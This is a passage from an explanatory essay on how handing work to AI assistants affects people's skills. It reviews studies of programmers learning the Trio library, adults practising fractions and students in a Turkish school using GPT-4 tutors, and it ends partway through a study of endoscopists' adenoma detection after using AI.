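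The advantage over conventional lessons came mainly from children who already had better spatial memory. The length of training also seems to matter. *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) found no significant advantage in calculation after a year at an American school, where the youngest pupils struggled to master the abacus.

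Frank and Barner (2011), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, found that skilled users seem to store the imaginary abacus as a set of separate columns and can apparently manage only three or four at once. A real abacus can easily have nine, so even experts can do without one only when they work with fairly small numbers.

These studies support Krakauer's claim that people can turn an external tool into a mental skill, but they give less support to the idea that this is a property of the tool. The Indian children had over 100 hours of lessons, in which a teacher trained them to imagine the beads. Nobody showed that they would have learned to do this just by using an abacus to get answers.

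An experiment that Danaher describes in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) also suggests that it matters whether the person or the software does the work. Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues gave people a puzzle about ferrying travellers across a river under certain rules. One version of the software showed which moves the rules allowed, and the other left people to work this out. People with the prompts were quicker at first, but those without them later made fewer wrong moves and, eight months on, better remembered how to solve the puzzle. Both groups used a computer to solve the same puzzle, so using a digital tool can't by itself explain the difference.

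### Is a competitive artefact a bad thing?

Pencil and paper don't fit easily into either of Krakauer's types. Most people who sketch triangles never learn to do without sketches, and a mathematician who loses their pencil will work less well. A pencil may look as competitive as a calculator if the test is what people can do when the tool is gone, but the mathematician using it is still doing the mathematics. Danaher therefore divides complementary artefacts into those that work like training wheels, which people eventually remove, and those that go on helping without replacing anyone's thinking. He suspects that artefacts lie on a spectrum, but he puts pen and paper in the second group. In his article on Kirsh, he uses the benefits of external representations to explain why.

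A more basic objection is that losing a skill may not matter. Plato's Socrates feared that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now regret its invention. The novelist R. Scott Bakker, whom Danaher quotes, argues that Krakauer's distinction has "no reliable evaluative force", because every tool involves trade-offs and nobody can know in advance what AI will make possible. Danaher agrees that tools change which skills are worth having. But he doesn't think the success of writing proves much about AI, since people judge writing with hindsight and AI may replace a far wider range of abilities.

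In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher proposes judging each task separately. For example, his bank's software sorts his spending and suggests a budget. He no longer tries to track his spending in his head and has probably become worse at it, but he saves more money and never enjoyed the task. He advises against AI help when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefit is small. Losing access to the software would be a problem even for a task like budgeting, so he also considers how likely that is and how much harm it would do.

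This is a more useful guide than Krakauer's division because it separates whether a person loses a skill from whether they should care. It still requires people to predict what they will lose, which is hard when the loss is gradual.

Krakauer has continued to treat AI as a competitive technology, including in The Generalist's podcast episode *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025). That description fits when someone asks an AI assistant to solve x² + 6x = 7 and copies down the answer. But an assistant can also show each line of the working or check a student's own attempt. Unlike an abacus, it lets the student get the answer without doing any of the steps.

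## A programmer with an AI assistant: handing over routine operations

Programmers often have to use a library they don't know. A library is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can call on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave programmers two small jobs using Trio, a library for the programming language Python that lets a program get on with one thing while it waits for another. The first job was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. The core of such a timer could look like this:

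```
async def timer():
    for second in range(1, 11):
        await trio.sleep(1)
        print(second)
```

These lines count to ten, pausing for a second before each number. The word `await` makes the timer wait until the pause is over. If the programmer leaves it out, all ten numbers appear at once, along with a warning.

Someone who knows Python but not Trio can work this out from the documentation, or they can ask an AI assistant to write it. On Kirsh's account, it makes sense to ask if that lowers the total cost of the mental steps, the external steps and the coordination between them. Asking affects each part of the job differently:

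| Operation | What costs less | What costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling syntax | Remembering or looking up terms such as `trio.sleep` | Very little |
| Writing standard code | Working out and typing the lines | Describing the job and reading someone else's solution |
| Finding a bug | Thinking of possible causes | Explaining the fault and testing the suggested fix |
| Choosing a design | Coming up with options | Explaining what the program is for and comparing options |
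| Judging the result | Writing tests | Working out what the code does without having written it |

Syntax is the safest thing to hand over, because a misspelt name usually stops the program and produces an error message. A poor design may give no warning. For example, the code can run without errors whether or not the timer stops when another part of the program fails. The right choice depends on what the program is for, which the assistant can take into account only if the programmer explains it.

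### Kirsh's closed world

Kirsh calls the setting of his triangle example a closed world. He means that the person has nobody to ask, no tool that produces new results and no process to watch, and could in principle work everything out by thinking.

Programming doesn't fit this assumption even without AI. A programmer who runs the timer and sees ten numbers appear at once has learned something by watching a process. Kirsh also drops the assumption later in his paper, when he discusses the orrery. An AI assistant fits it far less well. Nobody could work out by reflection that Trio's pause function is called `trio.sleep`, because the name is only a convention, but the assistant can supply the name, the code around it and an explanation.

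Applying Kirsh's account to AI raises two problems. A sketch helps partly because drawing it makes people notice things, but a programmer can get finished code without noticing anything. The code may also be wrong, so coordination includes checking whether it is correct.

Some of the benefits Kirsh describes don't depend on who wrote the code. The code stays on the screen while the programmer thinks, and the programmer can put two parts side by side to compare them, or send the code to a colleague and ask about a specific line. Neth and Payne's coin experiment gives some reason to expect these benefits to be real, since people who were given a good layout did about as well as people who could move the coins themselves.

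Running the code also shows that its parts can work together, but perhaps only some of the time. Kirsh writes that a construction is consistent all of the time only if it runs "under all orderings". This matters for a library like Trio, which switches between several functions in an order that can vary. A timer that works once may fail when another function finishes sooner.

Other benefits depend on building something or experimenting with it oneself. Just as people who draw a triangle have to choose the lengths of its sides, a programmer who writes the timer may have to decide what happens when another function fails. If the assistant writes it, that decision is already made in the code, and the programmer may never realise there was a choice. Programmers can still recover some of the benefit by experimenting, for example by making a function fail on purpose, but they have to make the effort.

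In a footnote on software agents, Kirsh expects large gains when such tools multiply the power of people's basic strategies for interacting with things. An assistant that renames a function in forty files, or turns a program into a diagram, fits this description well because it makes rearranging and restating much faster. The footnote less clearly covers someone who pastes in the timer code without reading it. They finish the job sooner, but they haven't used any strategy of their own for the assistant to multiply.

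### When is it worth asking?

An invented example shows how the time can add up. Suppose a programmer would take 20 minutes to write some code alone. Asking an assistant takes 1 minute, and checking its answer takes 4. An error that the programmer misses will add 60 minutes of work later. The chance of missing one is 10% if they check the code and 40% if they don't.

| Choice | Calculation in minutes | Expected cost |
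|---|---|---|
| Write it alone | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Ask and check | 1 + 4 + (10% × 60) | 11 minutes |
| Ask without checking | 1 + (40% × 60) | 25 minutes |

Asking the assistant is the best choice here if the programmer checks the answer and the worst if they don't. Checking takes 4 minutes and saves an expected 18 minutes of trouble. It is worthwhile only if a missed error would take more than about 13 minutes to deal with. In a program that someone will use once and delete, an error might take only 5.

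The example understates how long working alone takes because it assumes the programmer makes no mistakes. If the programmer also had a 10% risk of leaving an error that takes 60 minutes to fix, working alone would take 26 minutes on average, slightly longer than using the assistant's code unchecked.

Asking can take much longer than a minute. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute session composing requests, and a few spent up to six minutes on one request. Checking the assistant's work may also be harder than expected. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academic staff and professional developers write one short piece of code themselves and another with an AI chat model. The experimenters then planted errors in both, for example by changing a plus to a minus. On average,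 participants finished searching their own code 20% faster and found 11% more errors in it.

Using the model had saved them a significant amount of time when writing the code, so they could still have saved time overall. But Oertel and colleagues warn that people may lose some of this time later, when they need to understand the code, and that they can lose more than they saved. Each task involved only a single method, a short named section of a program, so the results may not apply to large systems. The model was also fairly small. When the researchers gave it only the description of one task, a calculator for exam grades, it failed on the first attempt ten times out of ten. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, which would make asking it more attractive and might make checking its output less worthwhile.

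The calculation also leaves out lost practice. Suppose writing the code alone would teach the programmer enough to cut the risk of missing an error in later AI-written code from 10% to 5%. That would save 3 minutes on each later job. Working alone takes 9 minutes longer today, so the programmer would make up the time after three more jobs with the same library. A programmer who will never use the library again gains nothing from learning it.

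Practice may matter more over a career. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that people need expertise to write good requests and check the answers, and may lose that expertise by handing work over. In the invented example, the programmer's risk of missing an error could slowly rise above 10% while they still assumed their checks were as good as ever.

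### What programmers learned with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin tested how much programmers learn about a new Python library, Trio, when they have AI help. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and Shen did the work on a fellowship programme run by the company. They recruited 52 programmers through an online work platform. All had more than a year's experience of Python and used it at least weekly, but none had used Trio.

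Shen and Tamkin gave participants 35 minutes to write the timer and a second program, which had to retrieve records and handle missing ones, and told them to work as fast as possible. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could see their code and write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind Trio.

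According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference was large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

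The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, typically three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them. They also had more errors specific to Trio, such as leaving out `await`, and the quiz covered the ideas behind these.

The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and identified six patterns:

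| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
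| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no assistant. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in Trio or better at learning. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the patterns caused the scores.

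In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus argues that the two main groups weren't comparable either. The people without AI had to use an unfamiliar online editor, apparently without code completion, which suggests the rest of a line. So they lacked ordinary tools as well as AI, and they were under time pressure. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of speed. It casts less doubt on the quiz result, because worse tools and more stress should normally lower scores, yet the group without AI did better. Typing every name in full might have helped them remember the library, but that benefit would have come from the extra practice.

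jenniferplusplus also objects that the people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code spent the longest on the task and still scored lowest. If time and errors helped people learn, these people should have done well. But Shen and Tamkin's explanation depends on people fixing the errors themselves. Those who asked only about concepts also met many errors, fixed them without help, and averaged 65%.

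The objection that the quiz came too soon is harder to answer. A quiz taken a few minutes after the task doesn't measure what people will remember a month later, or whether they would learn Trio properly if their job required it. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge both limits. They also expect that AI agents, which edit a program directly and need less input from the user, would reduce learning further.

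The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but says they might make up for this by doing more tasks. If they learned 75% as much from each task, they would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study was not nearly that much faster. But Goedecke notes that about half of the group spent time retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and calculates that the others were 25% faster than people without AI. Taking 25% less time would allow a third more tasks, which would be just enough if people learned as much from later tasks as from earlier ones.

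Longer-term evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. For most users, a practice pattern that the study links to AI was associated with slower improvement. This wasn't true of people on the rosters of two leading programming contests. They may have used AI to supplement their practice while others used it to replace practice, but the study didn't assign anyone to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

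### What makes an operation low-level?

Handing over low-level operations might seem safe. These are routine steps in a larger task whose goal and standard of success the person still sets. Shen and Tamkin describe remembering the syntax of functions as "low-level code writing", and expect it to matter less than designing whole systems as AI coding tools spread. They left code writing out of their quiz because an AI assistant or a web search can easily correct a syntax error.

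But whether a step is low-level depends partly on the person's goal. In a pilot study with 20 people, several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format text. Only 60% of the group without AI finished both programs, compared with 90% of the group with it. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study how people learned Trio, so they treated these difficulties as a distraction and gave everyone hints in the main study. In a beginners' Python course, formatting text might be the whole point of the lesson.

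The AI group was significantly faster in the pilot but not in the main study. The pilot and the change in results are both too small to prove much, but they suggest a good part of the time saved came from not having to remember syntax.

A person's goal can also affect what they remember when an aid does the same work for them. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and others, each with 172 people, in which offloading improved performance on a task but made people do worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, the harm to memory almost disappeared, even though the experimenters made them offload. Shen and Tamkin's participants also knew a quiz was coming, but they had instructions to hurry, and many still learned little.

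How much a programmer hands over also depends on their expertise. An experienced Trio user who asks for a timer can see at a glance whether `await` is missing, so they still decide whether the code is acceptable even though they didn't write it. A beginner may have to accept whatever the assistant produces. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) compares people who use AI to managers, and argues that a manager who can't judge a junior colleague's work is only approving it. On this view, a beginner who asks for the timer has handed over some of the judging along with the writing. They can test whether ten numbers appear a second apart, but they may not know which other tests to run.

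*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared handing over syntax with handing over most of the code writing. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an AI agent that edited their files directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax, in snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

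Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they were worse at recognising which pieces of code were in their own program and at saying what a piece was for. They weren't clearly worse at predicting what would happen if someone changed a line, a skill that is arguably more useful to a programmer than remembering what a file contains. However, when they had to add features without the agent, their better starting code gave them little advantage.

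In both groups, students who had done well on an earlier web programming test understood their code better. With the chatbot, they also produced better programs, but with the agent, everyone's programs were about equally good. So an employer or teacher who saw only the agent users' programs would have had trouble telling who understood the code.

### How to describe what someone hands over

Jose, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Outsourcing cognition*, divide offloading into three types. Assistive offloading supports thinking without interfering with it, as a reminder does. Substitutive offloading replaces some of the thinking, as when a search engine completes a query. Disruptive offloading goes further and leaves people passive and less able to direct or reflect on their own thoughts. The article is an opinion piece that draws on earlier research and reports no new data.

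These definitions include the effects they are supposed to explain. If a programmer's request counts as assistive only when it does no harm, the label can't help predict whether a request will do harm. Jose and colleagues also treat calculators as aids that support thinking, whereas Krakauer treats them as typical of tools that replace it. Both can be right, because a calculator may spare an engineer a distraction but deprive a child of practice.

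Adhikari borrows the three types and defines them more by what the person hands over. Looking up a reference is assistive, having AI summarise a set of papers instead of reading them is substitutive, and letting it decide which questions matter is disruptive. For the programmer, these might be asking for the name of a Trio function, asking for the whole timer, and asking what the program should do. This version is easier to apply, but Adhikari still assumes that the third type damages people's thinking. The paper is also conceptual, so it doesn't test that assumption.

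*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes dependent from autonomous offloading and argues that how people offload matters more than how much. Jose and colleagues, however, conclude that the amount is crucial, along with people's awareness of what they are doing. A count of requests would miss the difference between Shen and Tamkin's participants who asked about concepts and those who asked the assistant to do everything. But the amount could still matter among people who use AI in the same way.

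A more neutral approach is to record who performs each step. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, calls this the execution locus and separates it from who sets the goals, chooses the standards, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement. Two people might each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the main argument. A programmer could let an assistant write every line while keeping control of the design and the tests. Another could type every line but accept the assistant's design without question.

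This record has the advantage of describing what happened without prejudging whether it was harmful. But it has to cover mental steps as well as visible ones. Shen and Tamkin's participants who retyped the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. Who thought about a line is much harder to tell from a screen recording than who typed it.

Ru hasn't tested the proposal, and says it would lose much of its value if such records predicted no more than the amount of AI use does. Shen and Tamkin's results only hint that the records might predict more. The four people who had the assistant write everything scored 39%, while the two who had it write code and then asked questions to understand that code scored 86%.

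## Learners who lose their AI assistant: fractions and school mathematics

People who do worse without an AI assistant are functionally dependent on it, but using it may not have changed them. Comparing their unaided scores from before and after they used it, as with the bookkeeper, isn't enough to show a residual change either.

As Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues explain in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), people also improve, forget and get tired without AI. So researchers need to know how the same people would have done after a different history, such as practising alone:

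*residual change = unaided score after using AI − unaided score after the alternative*

Suppose a student could solve five fraction problems out of ten before using an assistant and six afterwards, but would have reached eight by practising alone. The residual change is −2, even though the student improved. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same student, so they randomly assign students to groups and compare the averages.

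The result also depends on when researchers test people. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some talked to an AI that argued against their particular misconception, while others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Straight afterwards, the first group believed the misconception less strongly than the second, by 37 points on a 100-point scale. Two months later the gap was 21 points. Only 6 points of that narrowing came from belief rising again in the first group. The other 10 came from the neutral group, whose belief had fallen without any correction, so the smaller gap makes the benefit look as if it faded more than it did. A single test straight after the conversation would have missed both changes, and a later test of the first group alone would have missed the larger one, in the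 neutral group.

People who lose an AI assistant sometimes make errors that its absence clearly can't explain, because they apparently learned them from the AI. In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, which the same paper describes, medical students practised a simulated diagnosis task with an AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of difficult case. When they later worked alone, they got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had never had the AI.

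### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The first two used fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Adding the fractions in brackets gives 11/12, and multiplying that by 3/5 gives 11/20.

In the first experiment, everyone had 12 practice problems. One group worked alone and the other had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem. The assistant already had the problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the practice problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

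The third experiment used reading questions of the kind found in American college entrance tests, with five for practice and three for the test. These are the results once everyone was working alone:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, without AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
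| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is the most striking result and the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Someone in the AI group who couldn't add fractions could still solve enough practice problems by copying answers. The researchers removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone, but only 6 of the 191 who had AI. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the gap. The exclusions could in principle explain the whole gap, because if everyone removed had scored zero on the test, the averages would have been about 55% with AI and 54% without.

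The second experiment fixed this problem by giving everyone three easy fractions before practice began. The researchers removed people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, which cut about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap shrank to 6 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Since each person had three test problems, that is about one extra failure for every six people. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). People who had solved all three easy fractions showed a similar gap, solving 78% of the test problems after practicing with AI and 85% after practicing without it.

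In the reading experiment, both differences were too large to attribute to chance, but the design was weaker. Only one question beforehand checked whether the groups were equally able. The people without AI also had a panel of tips during practice, such as looking for the one wrong detail in an otherwise good answer. These tips might have taught them something useful.

Skips count as failures, and in each experiment they account for roughly half of the gap between the groups. So some of what looks like lower ability may be less willingness to try. The paper's title mentions reduced persistence, but the evidence for it comes from the experiment with the selection problem and the small reading experiment. The larger and better-controlled fractions experiment is evidence of only a modest loss in performance.

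It also doesn't show that anyone forgot how to do fractions. The people who worked alone practiced on 11 problems, and one of the three test problems was an exact repeat of one of these. Someone who had worked it out by hand had an advantage over someone who had copied 11/20 from a panel. The AI group probably missed an improvement that the others made, as the student in the invented example did.

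### Answers, hints and disappointment

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The results seem to point to a simple lesson:

| How they used the assistant | People | Problems later solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% |

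People who asked the assistant for hints did about as well as those who never had it, and people who took answers did worse. But people chose how to use the assistant, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did, so the keener ones may have been more likely to ask for hints. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

The last two rows show that either some selection of this kind happened or chance played a large part. People who ignored the assistant and people who never had one were essentially all practising alone, yet the first group solved 12 percentage points more. They were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. The groups didn't differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, but easy problems can't separate fairly good people from very good ones. Once the strongest people have put themselves in the "not at all" row, the people left in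 the other rows will look weaker than a full comparison group, even if the assistant did them no harm.

Losing the assistant may also have annoyed participants. Liu and colleagues partly allowed for this in the second experiment by giving the group without AI a panel and then removing it, which controls for the surprise of a changed screen. But that panel contained three worked solutions the group had already seen, so few of them are likely to have missed it much. The AI group lost something that would answer every question, and with no money at stake, some may have decided that the last three problems weren't worth the effort.

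The researchers offer two explanations. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to, and people who always get help may never find out what they can do. The researchers tested neither explanation, nor did they test whether disappointment played a part. A longer delay before the test would help separate these possibilities, because annoyance should fade within hours, whereas someone who missed out on practice will still lack it the next day. Paying people for correct answers would also help, because it would give everyone a reason to try. Everyone took the test immediately and for a fixed fee, so the 6-point gap could reflect missed practice, a bad mood or both. A bad mood is also a change in the person, but few people would call it a loss of skill.

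### The Turkish school experiment

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI help with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades, which gave them more reason to try. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the sessions in detail.

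Four 90-minute sessions together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and students then worked through practice problems before taking an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to help the student solve the problem. The rest had a guided tutor, also built on GPT-4. Its instructions included the correct solution, common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

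Students with textbooks scored 0.28 out of 1 on the practice problems. The plain chatbot raised this by 0.137 (48%), and the guided tutor raised it by 0.361 (127%). In the exam, students with textbooks scored 0.32. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 0.054 (17%) lower, while those who had used the guided tutor scored almost the same as the textbook group.

Bastani and colleagues report that users of the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and users of the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Both kinds of AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the researchers found no significant narrowing in the exam.

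The plain chatbot may have done harm because students didn't engage with the practice problems themselves. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used it as a "crutch", often by asking for the answer. The chatbot may also have taught them its mistakes. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. If students had learned these mistakes, their exam marks should have suffered most on problems like those the chatbot had got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of method and weak evidence of it for errors in arithmetic.

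The fractions experiments fit this explanation, because Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards. But the comparison between the two chatbots can't settle whether the explanation is right, because the guided tutor differed from the plain one in two ways. It had the right answers and it withheld them from students, and either difference may have helped those who did well with it.

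### Why 44 classrooms are fewer than they look

The 17% drop became one of the best-known findings about AI and learning. Cash and colleagues cite it as an example of how handing over practice can prevent people from learning a skill. In October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the evidence for the drop is weaker than it seemed.

The experiment produced 2,848 pairs of practice and exam marks from only 44 classrooms. Students in the same classroom share a teacher, a timetable and any disruption on the day, so a bad lesson may lower twenty or thirty marks together. Treating those marks as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are. Bastani and colleagues allowed for this, but the standard correction works well only with many groups of similar size, and the experiment had 17 classrooms with textbooks, 13 with the plain chatbot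 and 14 with the guided tutor.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues first reproduced the original figures exactly. They then recalculated the uncertainty with two methods designed for small numbers of groups, which gave similar results. The differences from the textbook group, with 95% confidence intervals from the first method, are:

| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +0.137 (0.046 to 0.228) | −0.054 (−0.124 to 0.015) |
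| Guided tutor | +0.361 (0.275 to 0.447) | −0.004 (−0.042 to 0.033) |

The practice gains are still well supported, but the exam loss is now uncertain, with an interval from a 39% drop in marks to a 5% rise. The difference in exam marks between the two chatbots is also uncertain (0.050, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.120), so the experiment doesn't establish that students learned more from the guided tutor than from the plain chatbot.

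The estimate also depends on how the analysis treats teachers. Bastani and colleagues adjusted for differences between them, which is sensible if some teachers get better results. But six of the 13 classrooms with the plain chatbot had teachers who taught no class in either of the other groups, so those classrooms can't be compared with another group under the same teacher. Without the adjustment, the estimated loss falls from 0.054 to 0.020.

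The plain chatbot may still have done harm, since most of the interval is below zero and a loss is more likely than a gain. But the 17% figure is not an established fact. It is safer to conclude that a very large improvement during practice left no detectable improvement minutes later. The guided tutor more than doubled practice marks, yet the reanalysis rules out an exam gain of more than about 0.03. A school that judged the tutor by practice marks would have badly overestimated how much it taught.

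Neither analysis can say what students remembered the following week, because the exam took place in the same session as the practice.

### People who learned more by doing less

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied people learning to write better cover letters. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a bad letter alone, some with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it using the principles, and some didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

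People who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but they wrote better letters afterwards. Their advantage was 0.38 standard deviations, enough to put the average member of that group ahead of about 65% of those who practised alone. It was just as large in another unaided test the next day. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that those who practised alone would do better.

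The advantage may be smaller in practice than it sounds. An AI model marked the letters on the same five principles the tool had applied, so the scores measure how well people had picked up one style. Human judges also saw pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview. People who had practised with AI won 54% of their comparisons, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone.

In a later experiment, Lira and colleagues traced the benefit to seeing the AI's writing. They showed some people a letter that the AI had rewritten and did not let them edit it. These people typed nothing and spent less time than anyone else, but improved as much as those who had practised with the tool.

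This would probably not work with fractions. A reader can see what makes a good letter good, such as short paragraphs and important points placed first, but the answer 11/12 doesn't show how to add 2/3 and 1/4. Lira and colleagues note that in mathematics and programming a final answer often doesn't reveal how someone reached it, and Danaher made the same observation about the calculator.

The experiments also differ in how much people learned by practising alone. They probably learned something in the fractions study, but almost nothing in the letter-writing study, where people who had practised alone wrote no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. The AI users in that study therefore missed little learning by putting in less effort.

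In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests of facts and concepts, which would put the average one ahead of about 61% of those who had worked without it. The advantage was still there a week later. These students had no special tutor to stop them asking for answers, so unrestricted access doesn't always hold learners back. AI may be better suited to learning about a topic than to learning a procedure, because an explanation of a topic contains much of what the student needs to know.

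### When does taking answers cost a learner something?

The clearest losses occur when people are still learning a skill or have room to improve at it, because they miss practice that would have helped them. Most adults in the fractions experiments had presumably learned fractions at school, but the problems were hard enough that even the group without AI got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were new to the library they had to learn. These experiments don't address whether people lose a skill they have already mastered.

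Whether learners get answers or hints also seems to matter, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Participants in the fractions experiment chose for themselves which to ask for, and the Turkish exam results can't separate the two chatbots. A study of chess clubs offers some further support. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that over three months, students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students whose software decided when to help. An INSEAD Knowledge article, apparently about the same study, reports that help on demand reduced learning even among the most motivated students, and that both beginners and advanced players relied on it too much.

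Both groups of chess players improved, and the figures don't include players who had no AI. They suggest that the timing of help matters, but they don't show that help on demand is worse than no help. They are also evidence against the idea that learners will reliably ask for hints once they know that hints are better for them. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on both the chess study and the Turkish one, compares the temptation to eating "just" one of something and then having more.

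Hints may matter mainly because they leave the learner some work to do. If so, a complete answer should do little harm to someone who has already attempted the problem, or who goes on to solve similar ones alone. Lira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people learn more when they try a task before using AI than when they use AI first. In the fractions experiments, the people who took answers had no practice working alone between the first problem and the test. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot had very little, at least during the session.

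This makes lost practice the most plausible cause of the losses, but nobody has isolated it. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same accurate assistant, randomly assign people to get answers or hints, and have half of each group solve a few problems alone before a test some days later. If the answer group caught up after solving those few problems, teachers could worry less about whether students use AI for homework and more about whether they also do some without it.

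## Endoscopists after months with AI: losing a practised skill

Researchers need to follow experts for months to find out whether AI can weaken a skill people have already mastered. The best-known attempt involves endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, growths that aren't cancer but can turn into it. Adenomas can usually be removed on the spot, so finding them helps to prevent cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

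AI software can analyse the camera's picture as the doctor works and mark anything that looks like a growth. Unlike a chat assistant, it doesn't respond to requests or write text. It only helps the doctor notice growths, and the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Once installed, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software was introduced with three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies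 after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to it.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
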